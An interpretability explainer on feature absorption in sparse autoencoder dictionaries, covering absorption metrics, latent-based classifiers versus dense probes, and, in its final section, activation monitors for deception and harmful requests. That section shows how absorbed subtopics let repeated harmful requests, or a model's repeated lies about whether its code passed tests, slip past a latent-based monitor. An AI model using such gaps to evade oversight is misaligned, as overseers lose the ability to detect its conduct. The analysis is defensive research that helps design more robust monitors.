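Dictionary size also helps tell hedging from absorption, because hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption in wider ones. *Feature Hedging* measures hedging directly by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then training the extended SAE and an unextended copy on the same 250 million further tokens. If the old latents had mixed in features that now have their own latents, their decoders should change along the new latents' directions. The score, called hedging degree, is the average size of that change minus the average along random directions. It was highest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but no dictionary reached zero, even with 65,536. A real dictionary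 therefore probably has some hedging as well as absorption.

### The ablation metric

Chanin and colleagues designed their metric to show beyond doubt that absorption occurs and affects the model, so it counts only clear cases. For first letters, it has five steps:

1. Train a dense probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the tokens made of English letters, and keep the other 20 per cent for testing.
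2. Find the main latents. Start with the best single latent according to a k-sparse probe, and keep adding the next one as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This treats split latents as one detector.
3. Collect the test tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is at zero. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random sample of 200.
4. Put each token in a prompt that asks for its first letter. For every latent, estimate how far removing it would lower the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the other 25 letters.
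5. Count the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The scores in the last two steps are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. Removing latents one at a time would require a separate model run for each, so the fourth step uses integrated gradients. This method estimates each latent's effect by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the latent's actual value.

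The result is a rate:

absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly

The denominator of the absorption rate includes tokens on which the main latents worked. Suppose that the probe is right on 1,000 tokens, the main latents miss 150 of those, and 30 of the misses pass the last step. The absorption rate is then 3 per cent, but absorption explains 20 per cent of the misses and leaves the other 120 unexplained.

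The exact thresholds matter little for the clear cases. Chanin and colleagues report that almost any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 would work equally well, because it mainly serves to avoid compute-heavy ablations on irrelevant latents. A required lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would also work. In layers 0 to 3, comparing the correct letter with its strongest rival rather than with the average gave nearly the same curve, with slightly higher rates.

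The requirement for one dominant latent matters more. If two latents share the parent's direction, removing either may have only a moderate effect, and neither effect will exceed the other by 1.0. The metric also ignores any token on which a main latent fires weakly, so it misses partial absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some SAEs most cases of absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both. The metric can therefore greatly undercount absorption, and by different amounts in different dictionaries, which makes comparisons of their absorption rates less reliable.

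In Gemma-2-2B the metric also stops working after layer 17. The model first collects information about a word at that word's position. Around layer 18, attention heads move the first-letter information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues located this move with activation patching, which replaces activations at one layer and position and measures how the output changes. They expect absorption to continue in later layers, but their metric can't detect it there. The cut-off layer will differ for other models and tasks, so anyone who uses the metric on them needs to find the new cut-off.

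The metric also requires a prompt that the model can reliably answer with a single token that reveals the concept. Such a prompt is easy to write for first letters. For a concept such as deception, it is much harder to write a prompt whose answer depends on the model's representation of that concept in an earlier passage.

### The projection metric

Karvonen and colleagues avoid these limits in SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. Their metric measures which latents supply the probe's direction, but doesn't test whether the model uses that direction. Chanin and colleagues had outlined the same change in an appendix, but preferred ablation because they wanted causal evidence.

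The main latents come from a k-sparse probe and the same F1 rule as before. For each test token, let M be the main latents' total contribution to the probe's direction, and let B be the total from the absorbing latents:

M = Σ fᵢ (Dᵢ·p), summed over the main latents

B = Σ fᵢ (Dᵢ·p), summed over the absorbing latents

Here fᵢ is the value of latent i and Dᵢ is its decoder direction, scaled to length one. The candidate absorbing latents are all other latents that contribute a positive amount and reach a minimum cosine similarity with the probe. If there are more candidates than a chosen maximum, only those with the largest contributions count.

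A token can receive a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly, M is less than a·p, and B makes up at least a chosen share of a·p. Its score is then

absorption score = B / (B + M)

This value is the absorbing latents' share of the direction, so it falls between 0 and 1 when the main latent fires weakly. Because B is a sum, several latents can share the absorption. The dictionary's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, including those that score zero. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so a higher score is better.

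The benchmark's published settings remove most of the restrictions. The minimum share is 0, the minimum cosine similarity is −1, and the maximum number of absorbing latents is the size of the dictionary. Every other latent with a positive contribution therefore counts, however small. This avoids choosing a cut-off, which Chanin and colleagues thought would be hard to do in a principled way, but it also lets other causes of a miss raise the score.

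### One token scored both ways

All the numbers in this example are invented. The concept is "starts with S", the token is "snake", and the probe classifies it correctly. The activation contains 10.0 units of the probe's direction:

| Source | Value | Cosine with probe | Contribution | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent, "starts with S" | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "snake" | 50 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
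| "reptiles" | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| "animal nouns" | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "follows an adjective" | 15 | −0.04 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Offset and reconstruction error | – | – | 2.6 | – |

The "snake" latent has the largest ablation effect, 2.5 more than the next latent's. Its cosine similarity of 0.12 is also above the 0.025 threshold, so the token counts as a case of absorption under the ablation metric.

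Under the projection metric, M is 0 and B is 6.0 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 8.0, since the negative contribution doesn't count. M is below 10.0, and B supplies 80 per cent of the direction, so the score is 8.0 / (8.0 + 0) = 1.

The metrics agree here, but changing the token's numbers can separate them. In each case below, a·p is still 10.0, and the offset and reconstruction error supply whatever the latents do not:

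| Case | M | B | Ablation metric | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent replaces the main latent | 0 | 8.0 | Counts | 1.00 |
| The main latent fires weakly | 3.0 | 8.0 | Doesn't count | 0.73 |
| Two latents have removal effects of 2.1 and 1.8 | 0 | 8.0 | Doesn't count | 1.00 |
| The reconstruction loses most of the direction | 0 | 0.4 | Doesn't count | 1.00 |
| The main latent works, and 60 others contribute +0.1 or −0.1 each | 9.5 | 3.0 | Doesn't count | 0.24 |

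The projection metric improves on ablation when the main latent fires weakly or when two latents together represent the feature. In two other cases it reports absorption where there is little or none. When the main latent is silent, M is 0 and any positive B gives a score of 1, even if the SAE has lost 96 per cent of the direction. When 30 small positive contributions cancel 30 small negative ones, the metric counts only the positive ones.

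Requiring other latents to supply at least 40 per cent of a·p would remove both false alarms and keep the three cases of absorption. That threshold suits these invented numbers, and a real study would need to choose its own by inspecting tokens. Reporting how much of a·p ends up in the reconstruction error would also help, because this can't be determined from the score alone.

### A test on capitalised words

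Most of the evidence behind both metrics comes from first letters. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), Jakub Dvořák tested the metrics on whether a token is capitalised. He began by reproducing first-letter absorption in a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Last letters gave a similar pattern, with more absorption in sparser dictionaries.

Unlike the SAEBench score, his projection measure gives a rate, and it counts a token only when one latent other than the main one dominates the contributions, with a dominance ratio of 3. For "is capitalised", it flagged 12 per cent of 130 tokens (about 16). When he replaced the concept's direction with a random one as a control, it flagged 3 per cent (about 4). The ablation metric flagged none of 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

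Dvořák tested several simpler explanations for the zeros:

- The model might be unable to do the task. However, Gemma-2-9B judged capitalisation correctly 91 per cent of the time.
- Ablation might have no effect at the layer he used. At the same layer and L0 of the 9B model, though, the metric gave a rate of 4.5 per cent for spelling.
- The model might be less accurate on capitalisation than on spelling. He therefore lowered first-letter accuracy to about 90 per cent by giving the model fewer or corrupted examples in the prompt. The ablation metric still found absorption at a rate of about 1.7 to 3.5 per cent.

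These controls make it unlikely that the ablation metric malfunctioned on the 9B model. They don't show that the projection measure is wrong, because the two measures also disagree widely on spelling, where absorption is well established. As first-letter accuracy rose from 53 to 97 per cent, the ablation rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 per cent, while the projection rate stayed at about 60 per cent.

If the same ratio held for capitalisation, a projection rate of 12 per cent would correspond to an ablation rate of about 0.6 per cent, or one or two cases in 273 tokens and about four in 727. Finding no cases in the smaller set would be unremarkable. It would be more surprising in the larger set, but that set comes from the 2B model, while the 91 per cent accuracy figure comes from the 9B model. This estimate is rough, because the rates may come from differently selected sets of tokens.

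Dvořák's explanation is that a dictionary with 16,000 latents probably spreads a common, heavily correlated concept such as capitalisation over several latents, which he calls feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* uses the term differently, to mean mixing several features into one latent. Spreading one concept over several latents is closer to splitting, or to absorption shared among several latents. The ablation metric would miss shared absorption because no single latent would have a dominant effect. Ablating one latent might also have little effect because the model can recover the answer from other information in the activation. Ablating all the contributing latents together would help distinguish these possibilities, because the joint effect should be large if absorption is shared.

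The result is best treated as a warning about using either metric outside spelling. It comes from a single-author report without peer review, though the code and results are public. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a useful test, since the others had 9 to 33. All the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. Dvořák says he is extending the work to another SAE design and another property, but no follow-up, reply or independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines other SAEBench metrics but leaves out the absorption metric, on the grounds that it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring quality in general.

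### What each metric allows a user to say

If a token passes the ablation metric, the main latents were inactive, the probe could still detect the concept, and the model's answer depended heavily on one other latent. This doesn't prove that the latent acted through the concept's direction. A latent for a particular word might matter because later layers use it to retrieve the word's spelling, and its small overlap with the probe could be accidental. Chanin and colleagues ruled this out for "short" by removing the probe's direction from the latent and repeating the ablation. The standard metric doesn't include this check, so it should be added when making a claim about an important case.

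An absorption rate of zero shows only that no single latent clearly replaced the main latents on that task and at that layer. It doesn't show that the main latents have good recall or that absorption is absent.

A high projection score means that other latents supply a large share of the probe's direction relative to the main latents, but not that the model uses what they supply. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

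*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect a probe implies removing a latent would have with the measured effect of removing it, in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. Where the two effects had the same sign, the probe overstated the measured effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11. The probe also missed real effects, almost always because it used only the last position in the text and the latent didn't fire there. A projection test should therefore use activations from the position where the latent is supposed to fire.

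Low projection scores can be more informative than high ones, because the published settings count so many contributions as absorption. If a dictionary scores close to zero, its main latents supply nearly all of the concept's direction on most tokens. But the score is an average, so it can hide absorption on a few tokens. If 2 per cent of tokens have full absorption and the rest have none, the score is only 0.02.

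The two metrics work best in sequence. The projection metric takes less compute and works at every layer, so it can pick out suspicious tokens, provided that the user sets a minimum share and repeats the test with random directions. Ablation can then test those tokens in the layers where it works. When several latents appear to share the concept, the test should remove them as a group. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a suitable design, which subtracts the combined contribution of a set of latents from the activation and does the same with a random set of equal size. Without the random set, a drop in performance might only reflect the damage from removing many latents at once.

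Low recall is enough to show that a detector fails, so neither metric is needed for that. To measure how absorption affects a latent as a classifier, Chanin and colleagues recommend counting only cases where the latent does not fire at all. To measure how much absorption a dictionary contains, they recommend also counting cases where a latent fires weakly.

### Looking for absorption without labels

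Both metrics start from a labelled concept, but a dictionary may contain many thousands of unlabelled latents. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. In the two-feature example, absorption gives the main latent an encoder of p − c and a decoder of p, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, compared with 1 in the faithful dictionary.

The absorbing latent doesn't always have such a mismatch. A forum post from August 2025, *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, gives an equivalent solution in which the child's latent has p + c as both encoder and decoder, with an offset of −1. On p alone, its value is 1 − 1 = 0. On p + c, its value is 2 − 1 = 1, and it writes both features. Its encoder and decoder match, so the absorption is visible only in the main latent. Chanin and colleagues warn that encoders and decoders can also differ for reasons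 other than absorption. One plausible reason is that an encoder has to cancel interference from overlapping features. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate a latent, but nobody has established how often it indicates absorption in a real dictionary.

Retraining could give more specific evidence. *Feature Hedging* predicts that when a new latent takes over a child feature, the parent's encoder gains a negative component along the child's direction while its decoder stays the same. The extended dictionaries used to measure hedging could therefore also reveal absorption if someone compared the original latents' encoders before and after the extension. This takes a lot of compute because it requires training two dictionaries, and it would detect only absorption by the newly added latents.

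*Looking for feature absorption automatically* uses co-occurrence instead. A main latent and its absorbing latent should never fire on the same token, but removing either should have similar effects later in the model, because both write the parent's direction. The researchers removed latents from one Gemma Scope dictionary and recorded how each removal changed the latents of a later one. They then searched for pairs with similar effects that never fired together in about a million prompts.

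The search didn't work reliably. Some pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together once someone wrote a suitable prompt. Latents for single words were also a problem, because latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, even though neither absorbs the other. The similarity scores formed a single group, rather than the separate groups with and without absorption that the researchers had hoped for, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

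Some failures come from the search's assumptions. If the later dictionary has absorbed the same feature, the two latents affect different latents in that dictionary, so they have no shared effect to detect. The search also misses partial absorption because it requires that the two latents never fire together.

This kind of search may still help suggest pairs to test. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes giving a language model the two latents' labels and asking for a text where both concepts apply. For latents that seem to represent "starts with E" and "related to pachyderms", the model might suggest "elephant". If only the second latent fires on that word, the first has missed a true case, and the word can be used in a labelled test of whether absorption caused the miss.

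## Building a classifier from latents

When absorption causes a main latent to miss some cases of a concept, other latents in the dictionary still represent those cases. Someone building a classifier has four options, in order of complexity: use the main latent alone, combine it with its absorbing latents, train a k-sparse probe on a few latents, or train a dense linear probe directly on the model's activations.

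An invented example shows how absorption affects recall and precision. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 contain the concept. The main latent fires on 900 of these and on 47 other tokens, so its recall is 0.90 and its precision is 0.95. Twenty absorbing latents account for the 100 misses. Each covers five of them, or 0.5 per cent of the tokens that contain the concept.

### One latent, or a union of latents

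The main latent alone is the easiest classifier to understand, but it misses a tenth of the cases. Lowering the threshold doesn't recover them, because the latent is zero on the missed tokens, as it is on nearly all tokens without the concept.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common score for classifiers, understates this loss. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If a latent never fires on negatives and misses a share m of the positives, its AUC is 1 − m/2. A latent with a recall of 0.90 therefore has an AUC of 0.95, even though any threshold low enough to catch the positives it misses would also flag every negative.

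A union counts the concept as present if any of its latents fires. Each absorbing latent in the example adds only 0.005 to recall, so a recall of 0.95 needs ten of them and full recall needs all 20. Finding all 20 requires a sample that includes every child concept, and a random sample of about 1,200 positive cases has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The main latent will miss about 120 of those cases, and each miss needs a projection or ablation test to identify the absorbing latent. Real child concepts differ in size, so the last few points of recall may depend on latents that each cover far less than 0.5 per cent of cases.

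A union adds few false positives when every child implies the parent. Whenever a latent for "short" fires correctly, the token starts with S. Some of its errors would also be harmless, since firing on "shore" would be wrong for "short" but right for "starts with S". The latent can add a false positive to the union only when it fires on a token that doesn't start with S.

However, an absorbing latent may represent a concept that only overlaps with the parent, rather than a strict child. Its firings outside the parent concept are then false positives for the union. The table compares adding strict children, which each fire on five true cases and an average of 0.5 false ones, with adding overlapping latents, which each fire on five true cases and 45 false ones. The comparison assumes that no two latents share a false positive.

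| Absorbing latents added | Recall | Precision with strict children | Precision with overlapping latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 0.925 | 94.9% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 0.950 | 94.8% | 65.7% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 94.6% | 51.4% |

Before adding a latent to a union, it is therefore worth checking what share of all its firings fall within the parent concept. This share can't be calculated from its firings on the missed cases alone.

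### Letting a k-sparse probe choose

A k-sparse probe automates the search and learns a weight for each latent it selects, so it can give an overlapping latent a small weight instead of treating every firing as a detection. But the usual ways of choosing the k latents favour those that matter on many training examples, so they can miss a latent that absorbs the parent feature only for a rare child feature.

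One method ranks latents by how much their average value differs between positive and negative examples, but it can rank an absorbing latent below one with little connection to the concept. Suppose the main latent fires at a value of v on 90 per cent of positives, which gives it a difference of about 0.9v. An absorbing latent that fires five times as strongly, as the "short" latent did, but on only 0.5 per cent of positives, has a difference of 0.025v. A weakly related latent that fires at v on 30 per cent of positives and 25 per cent of negatives has a difference of 0.05v.

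Choosing latents by their weights in an L1-penalised probe, as Chanin and colleagues do, is also biased against absorbing latents. Each one helps to classify very few examples, and because it fires strongly, it needs only a small weight to do so.

The training set may also be too small to include rare children. Among 1,024 examples, half of them positive, a child that makes up 0.5 per cent of positive cases will appear two or three times on average, and has an 8 per cent chance of not appearing at all. With 100 examples, split the same way, that chance is 78 per cent. If a latent never fires in training, the probe cannot learn from the data to include it.

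When k is small, even a perfect choice of latents would miss some cases. Chanin and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 15. In the invented example, 15 latents cover the main latent and 14 absorbing ones, giving a recall of 0.97. A larger k can include the remaining absorbing latents, but the training set must still contain enough cases to identify them.

### Dense probes and the sum over all latents

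Absorption doesn't affect a dense probe trained on the model's activations, because the probe doesn't use the dictionary. A probe that has learned the "starts with S" direction can detect it on words that weren't in its training data. But the probe needs labels, and it can fail in other ways, such as by learning something that only correlates with the concept in the training set.

The absorbed part can also be recovered from the dictionary without finding the absorbing latents one by one. Let p be the concept's direction, taken from a dense probe. Multiply every latent's value by the dot product of its decoder direction with p, then add up the results:

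score = Σ fᵢ (Dᵢ·p) = (â − d)·p

The second expression follows because the reconstruction â is the sum of the decoder directions, weighted by the latents' values, plus the constant offset d. The score is therefore a linear probe applied to the reconstruction, apart from a constant.

In the earlier two-feature example, the child's latent has a value of √2 on p + c, and its decoder's dot product with p is 1/√2. The score is √2 × 1/√2 = 1, the same as the main latent gives on p alone, so the gap disappears. In the "snake" example, the main latent contributes nothing, but the other latents contribute 6.0 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 7.4 of the 10.0 units in the activation. The offset and the reconstruction error account for the remaining 2.6.

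This score can detect cases that a probe trained on all the latents would miss. If no training example contains the word "snake", a probe that learns a separate weight for each latent has no basis for weighting the "snake" latent. The score takes each weight from the latent's decoder direction, so it works on child latents that never appeared in training.

The sum is harder to interpret than a union. A union is a short list of named latents that a person can inspect and correct, whereas the sum gives every latent in the dictionary a weight, usually a small one, and dozens can be active on a single token. Dropping the small weights would discard much of what the sum recovers, because absorbing latents often have low similarity to the probe. Each decision can still be broken down by latent, such as 6.0 units from "snake" and 1.6 from "reptiles", which can help someone find out why a detector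 fired. But calculating the score requires the probe p, and anyone who has p can apply it to the original activation and avoid the reconstruction error, so the sum has little advantage over the probe as a classifier.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of latents against ordinary probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They hoped that latents would make learning easier when the training data were poor, because a classifier would only have to choose among meaningful concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a tweet expresses happiness or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples, and the prompts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

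The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each dataset, the researchers took the layer 20 activation at the prompt's last token, ranked latents by the difference in average value described above, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the top 16 or 128. They used dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. At each size, they chose the dictionary with the highest L0 available because it gave the best probes.

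They compared these SAE probes with five methods trained directly on the activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best AUC on validation data.

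Comparing many SAE probes with many baselines on the test data could favor either group by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used their "quiver of arrows" test. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. The change in test AUC measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

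With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected this, since a good training set leaves little for the latents to add. The harder conditions were a better test of their hypothesis:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
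| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe no better on average |
| Covariate shift | Test inputs that differ from the training inputs | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

The quiver test assumes that the validation data resemble the test data. Label noise and covariate shift break that assumption, so those rows compare single methods. The covariate-shift test used eight datasets with 300 shifted examples each. Some were in another language, while others had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. A partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B, which left out covariate shift, also found no overall advantage for SAE probes, though they did better on a few datasets.

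A fair objection to using only the last token is that a concept may appear earlier in the text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 randomly chosen datasets, and the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and let both sides choose between one token and many, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent. Each of these percentages represents only a handful of wins, but the changes show how strongly the result depends on the baseline.

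The choice of layer may also have favoured the baselines. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept might have a clean latent in some other layer. A dense probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents is less able to do this. Choosing the best layer for each method on each dataset would show whether using layer 20 gave the baselines an advantage.

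### Whether absorption explains the gap

Kantamneni and colleagues explain the gap by saying that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and that some latents stop working when the inputs change. They cite absorption as a known problem with SAEs, but they don't measure it or attribute any of the gap to it.

Some of the results are consistent with absorption. Probes improved with more latents on almost all the datasets, usually smoothly, and dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better probes. But feature splitting would also make additional latents useful, and a higher L0 usually improves reconstruction. Dictionary size hardly affected the probes, although absorption is worse in larger dictionaries. This is only weak evidence against absorption as the main cause, because probes with many latents could have compensated for it.

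One failure resembles absorption but may have another cause. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on text translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. Absorption would require a more specific latent to supply the English latent's direction on French text, and nobody reported looking for one. The latent may simply represent the English phrase. Absorption explained only seven of the 327 Indonesian verbs that first-letter latents missed, so a miss should not be assumed to be absorption.

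An experiment could separate absorption from lost information by training the same kind of probe on the original activations, on the SAE's reconstructions and on a few latents. Any drop in probe performance from activations to reconstructions comes from information that the SAE loses. Absorption moves a concept's direction between latents but leaves it in the reconstruction, so it can contribute only to the drop from reconstructions to a few latents. Feature splitting and a poor choice of latents would also contribute to that second drop, but checking the missed cases could distinguish them from absorption.

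Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the negative results entirely to lost information. They argue that a reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the activation does, so a classifier has less information to use. This explains why classifiers do worse on reconstructions than on activations. It doesn't show that probes on latents must do worse, because the encoder is nonlinear. A linear classifier can sometimes do better on a nonlinear transformation of its inputs, even though the transformation adds no information.

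### Later evidence

The 2026 work on this question uses other data and methods instead of rerunning the 113 datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap between probes and latents on their synthetic benchmark to the SAEs themselves, though the benchmark doesn't isolate how much of the gap is due to absorption. The comparison also favours the probes somewhat, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise F1, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero.

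*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports a similar gap for images. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten categories, a supervised linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on its training data. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with a TopK dictionary and 0.752 with a ReLU dictionary. The paper notes that the methods didn't receive the same supervision, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

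The strongest contrary result is from Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-relevant datasets. Their probes used every latent, pooled over tokens and converted to zeros and ones. Such a probe doesn't have to leave out the absorbing latents, so absorption should harm it less than it harms a k-sparse probe. However, their baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted the latents to zeros and ones in their own pooled setting with 128 latents, the SAE probes performed worse.

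The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies differ in their representations, pooling, choice of latents, classifiers and baselines. It warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since both studies tested pooled latents. The disagreement therefore doesn't show whether using all the latents overcomes absorption.

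*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail to generalise to new combinations of familiar concepts (compositional generalisation). A dense probe therefore also needs testing on the kinds of input it will receive in use.

### When labels are missing

Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for SAE probes even with very small training sets, so scarce labels are a weak reason to use a latent. The case is stronger when there are no labels at all, because a latent with a plausible description is ready to use immediately. But nobody can measure its recall without labels. The tests described earlier need a few hundred positive cases, and anyone who collects that many can use some to train a dense probe and the rest to compare it with the latent.

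Bad labels are another possible reason. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA had labelled grammatical. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did.

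This is weaker evidence for the latent than it seems. With two labels, being right on a mislabelled sentence means disagreeing with its original label, so a classifier that fits the original labels less closely has an advantage on those sentences. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, which implies that the latent did worse where the original labels were right. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the original labels.

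### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the negative results with continued interest in SAEs. They distinguish tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. Deciding whether a text mentions dogs starts from a known concept, as does detecting harmful intent or deception. When a researcher looks for concepts that predict clicks on a headline, the concepts are the output. They are "unknown" in the sense that the researcher doesn't know beforehand which ones will be the answer, but they can be familiar concepts, such as surprise.

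The evidence that Peng and colleagues cite fits this division. They describe the 113-dataset study and work by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which four baselines, including logistic regression and prompting a language model, detected 500 specified concepts better than an SAE did. Their examples of SAEs being useful are searches for concepts that predict engagement with headlines or partisanship in congressional speeches, and studies of what a language model represents when it adds numbers or completes a poem. A dense probe can't start such a search, because someone has to name the concept before the probe can be trained. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts.

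Absorption weakens the case for discovery less than the case for classification, at least while recall is high. Suppose that 10 per cent of 30,000 headlines express surprise, and that people click on 8 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. A latent for surprise never fires wrongly, and its misses are a random sample of the cases:

| Latent's recall | Headlines on which it fires | Click rate when it fires | Click rate when it doesn't | Difference in standard errors |
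|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3,000 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 2,700 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 5.5 |
| 0.20 | 600 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.5 |

A researcher searching 16,000 latents must require a difference of about 4.7 standard errors to keep the chance of any false discovery below 5 per cent. A latent with a recall of 0.90 passes this threshold easily, but one with a recall of 0.20 does not. Such low recall is a realistic concern, because Anthropic's latents for brain sciences and transit infrastructure did not activate on most of the relevant snippets. The search might then miss the latent for the general concept and find only latents for a few of its more common special cases.

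Misses from absorption are also systematic. If surprise raises clicks only in celebrity news, and a latent for celebrity surprises has absorbed those cases, the general surprise latent will show no effect. The search can still find the specific latent, which in this case gives the more accurate answer. But a researcher who looks only at the general latent might wrongly conclude that surprise doesn't affect clicks.

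Absorption most weakens the case for using SAEs for discovery when people conclude that a concept is absent because they found no latent for it. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for auditing models and finding concepts that bias their outputs. A latent that reveals a bias is useful even if it misses many instances, because people can confirm the finding by other means. An audit that finds no such latent is much weaker evidence that the bias is absent.

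Latents can also reveal concepts that researchers did not know to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, and it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. Running a logistic-regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text revealed the same flaw in the dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a single classifier shows only its strongest signal, whereas separate latents can reveal several. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label examples of it and train a dense probe to detect the cases the latent misses.

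## Monitoring a model for deception and harmful content

A monitor checks a model in use and raises an alarm at signs of something unwanted, such as a request for help with a crime or an attempt to deceive the user. Many monitors read only the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys monitors that read the model's activations instead, which might catch deception that doesn't show in the output. Some use linear probes, and others raise an alarm when particular latents fire.

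A latent that fails to activate on some examples of its concept does more harm in monitoring than in document search, because operators are likely to assume that nothing is wrong when the monitor raises no alert. Barez and colleagues call such failures silent, because nothing warns the operator when a latent stops tracking its concept.

### Misses concentrated on one subject

Suppose a latent misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, and someone sends three on the same subject. If the misses are random and independent, it misses all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

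Now suppose that the latent catches everything except one subtopic, which makes up 5 per cent of cases and which a more specific latent has absorbed completely. Anyone who asks about that subtopic gets all three requests through. The probability that all three requests pass is therefore 0.05, which is 400 times the figure for random misses.

The table shows how many of 10,000 people would escape detection if each sent several harmful requests on a single subject. In the middle row, absorption is incomplete, and the latent misses 80 per cent of requests on a subtopic that makes up 6.25 per cent of cases.

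| Pattern of misses | Miss rate per request | Undetected after 1 request | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 500 | about 1 | 0 |
| One subtopic, usually missed | 5% | 500 | 320 | 67 |
| One subtopic, always missed | 5% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A test that counts single requests gives all three monitors the same score. They would also perform equally well if people chose a new subject at random for each request, but someone with a harmful project is likely to ask about it repeatedly. Similarly, if a model lies about one kind of thing, such as whether its code passed a test, a deception monitor that relies on a latent with a gap there will miss the lie each time.

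A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of cases independently would together miss 0.25 per cent, but if both miss the same cases, they still miss 5 per cent. Barez and colleagues recommend combining safeguards of different kinds. A dense probe on the activations is a good addition to a latent, because absorption doesn't affect the probe.

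### Taking the highest value in a text

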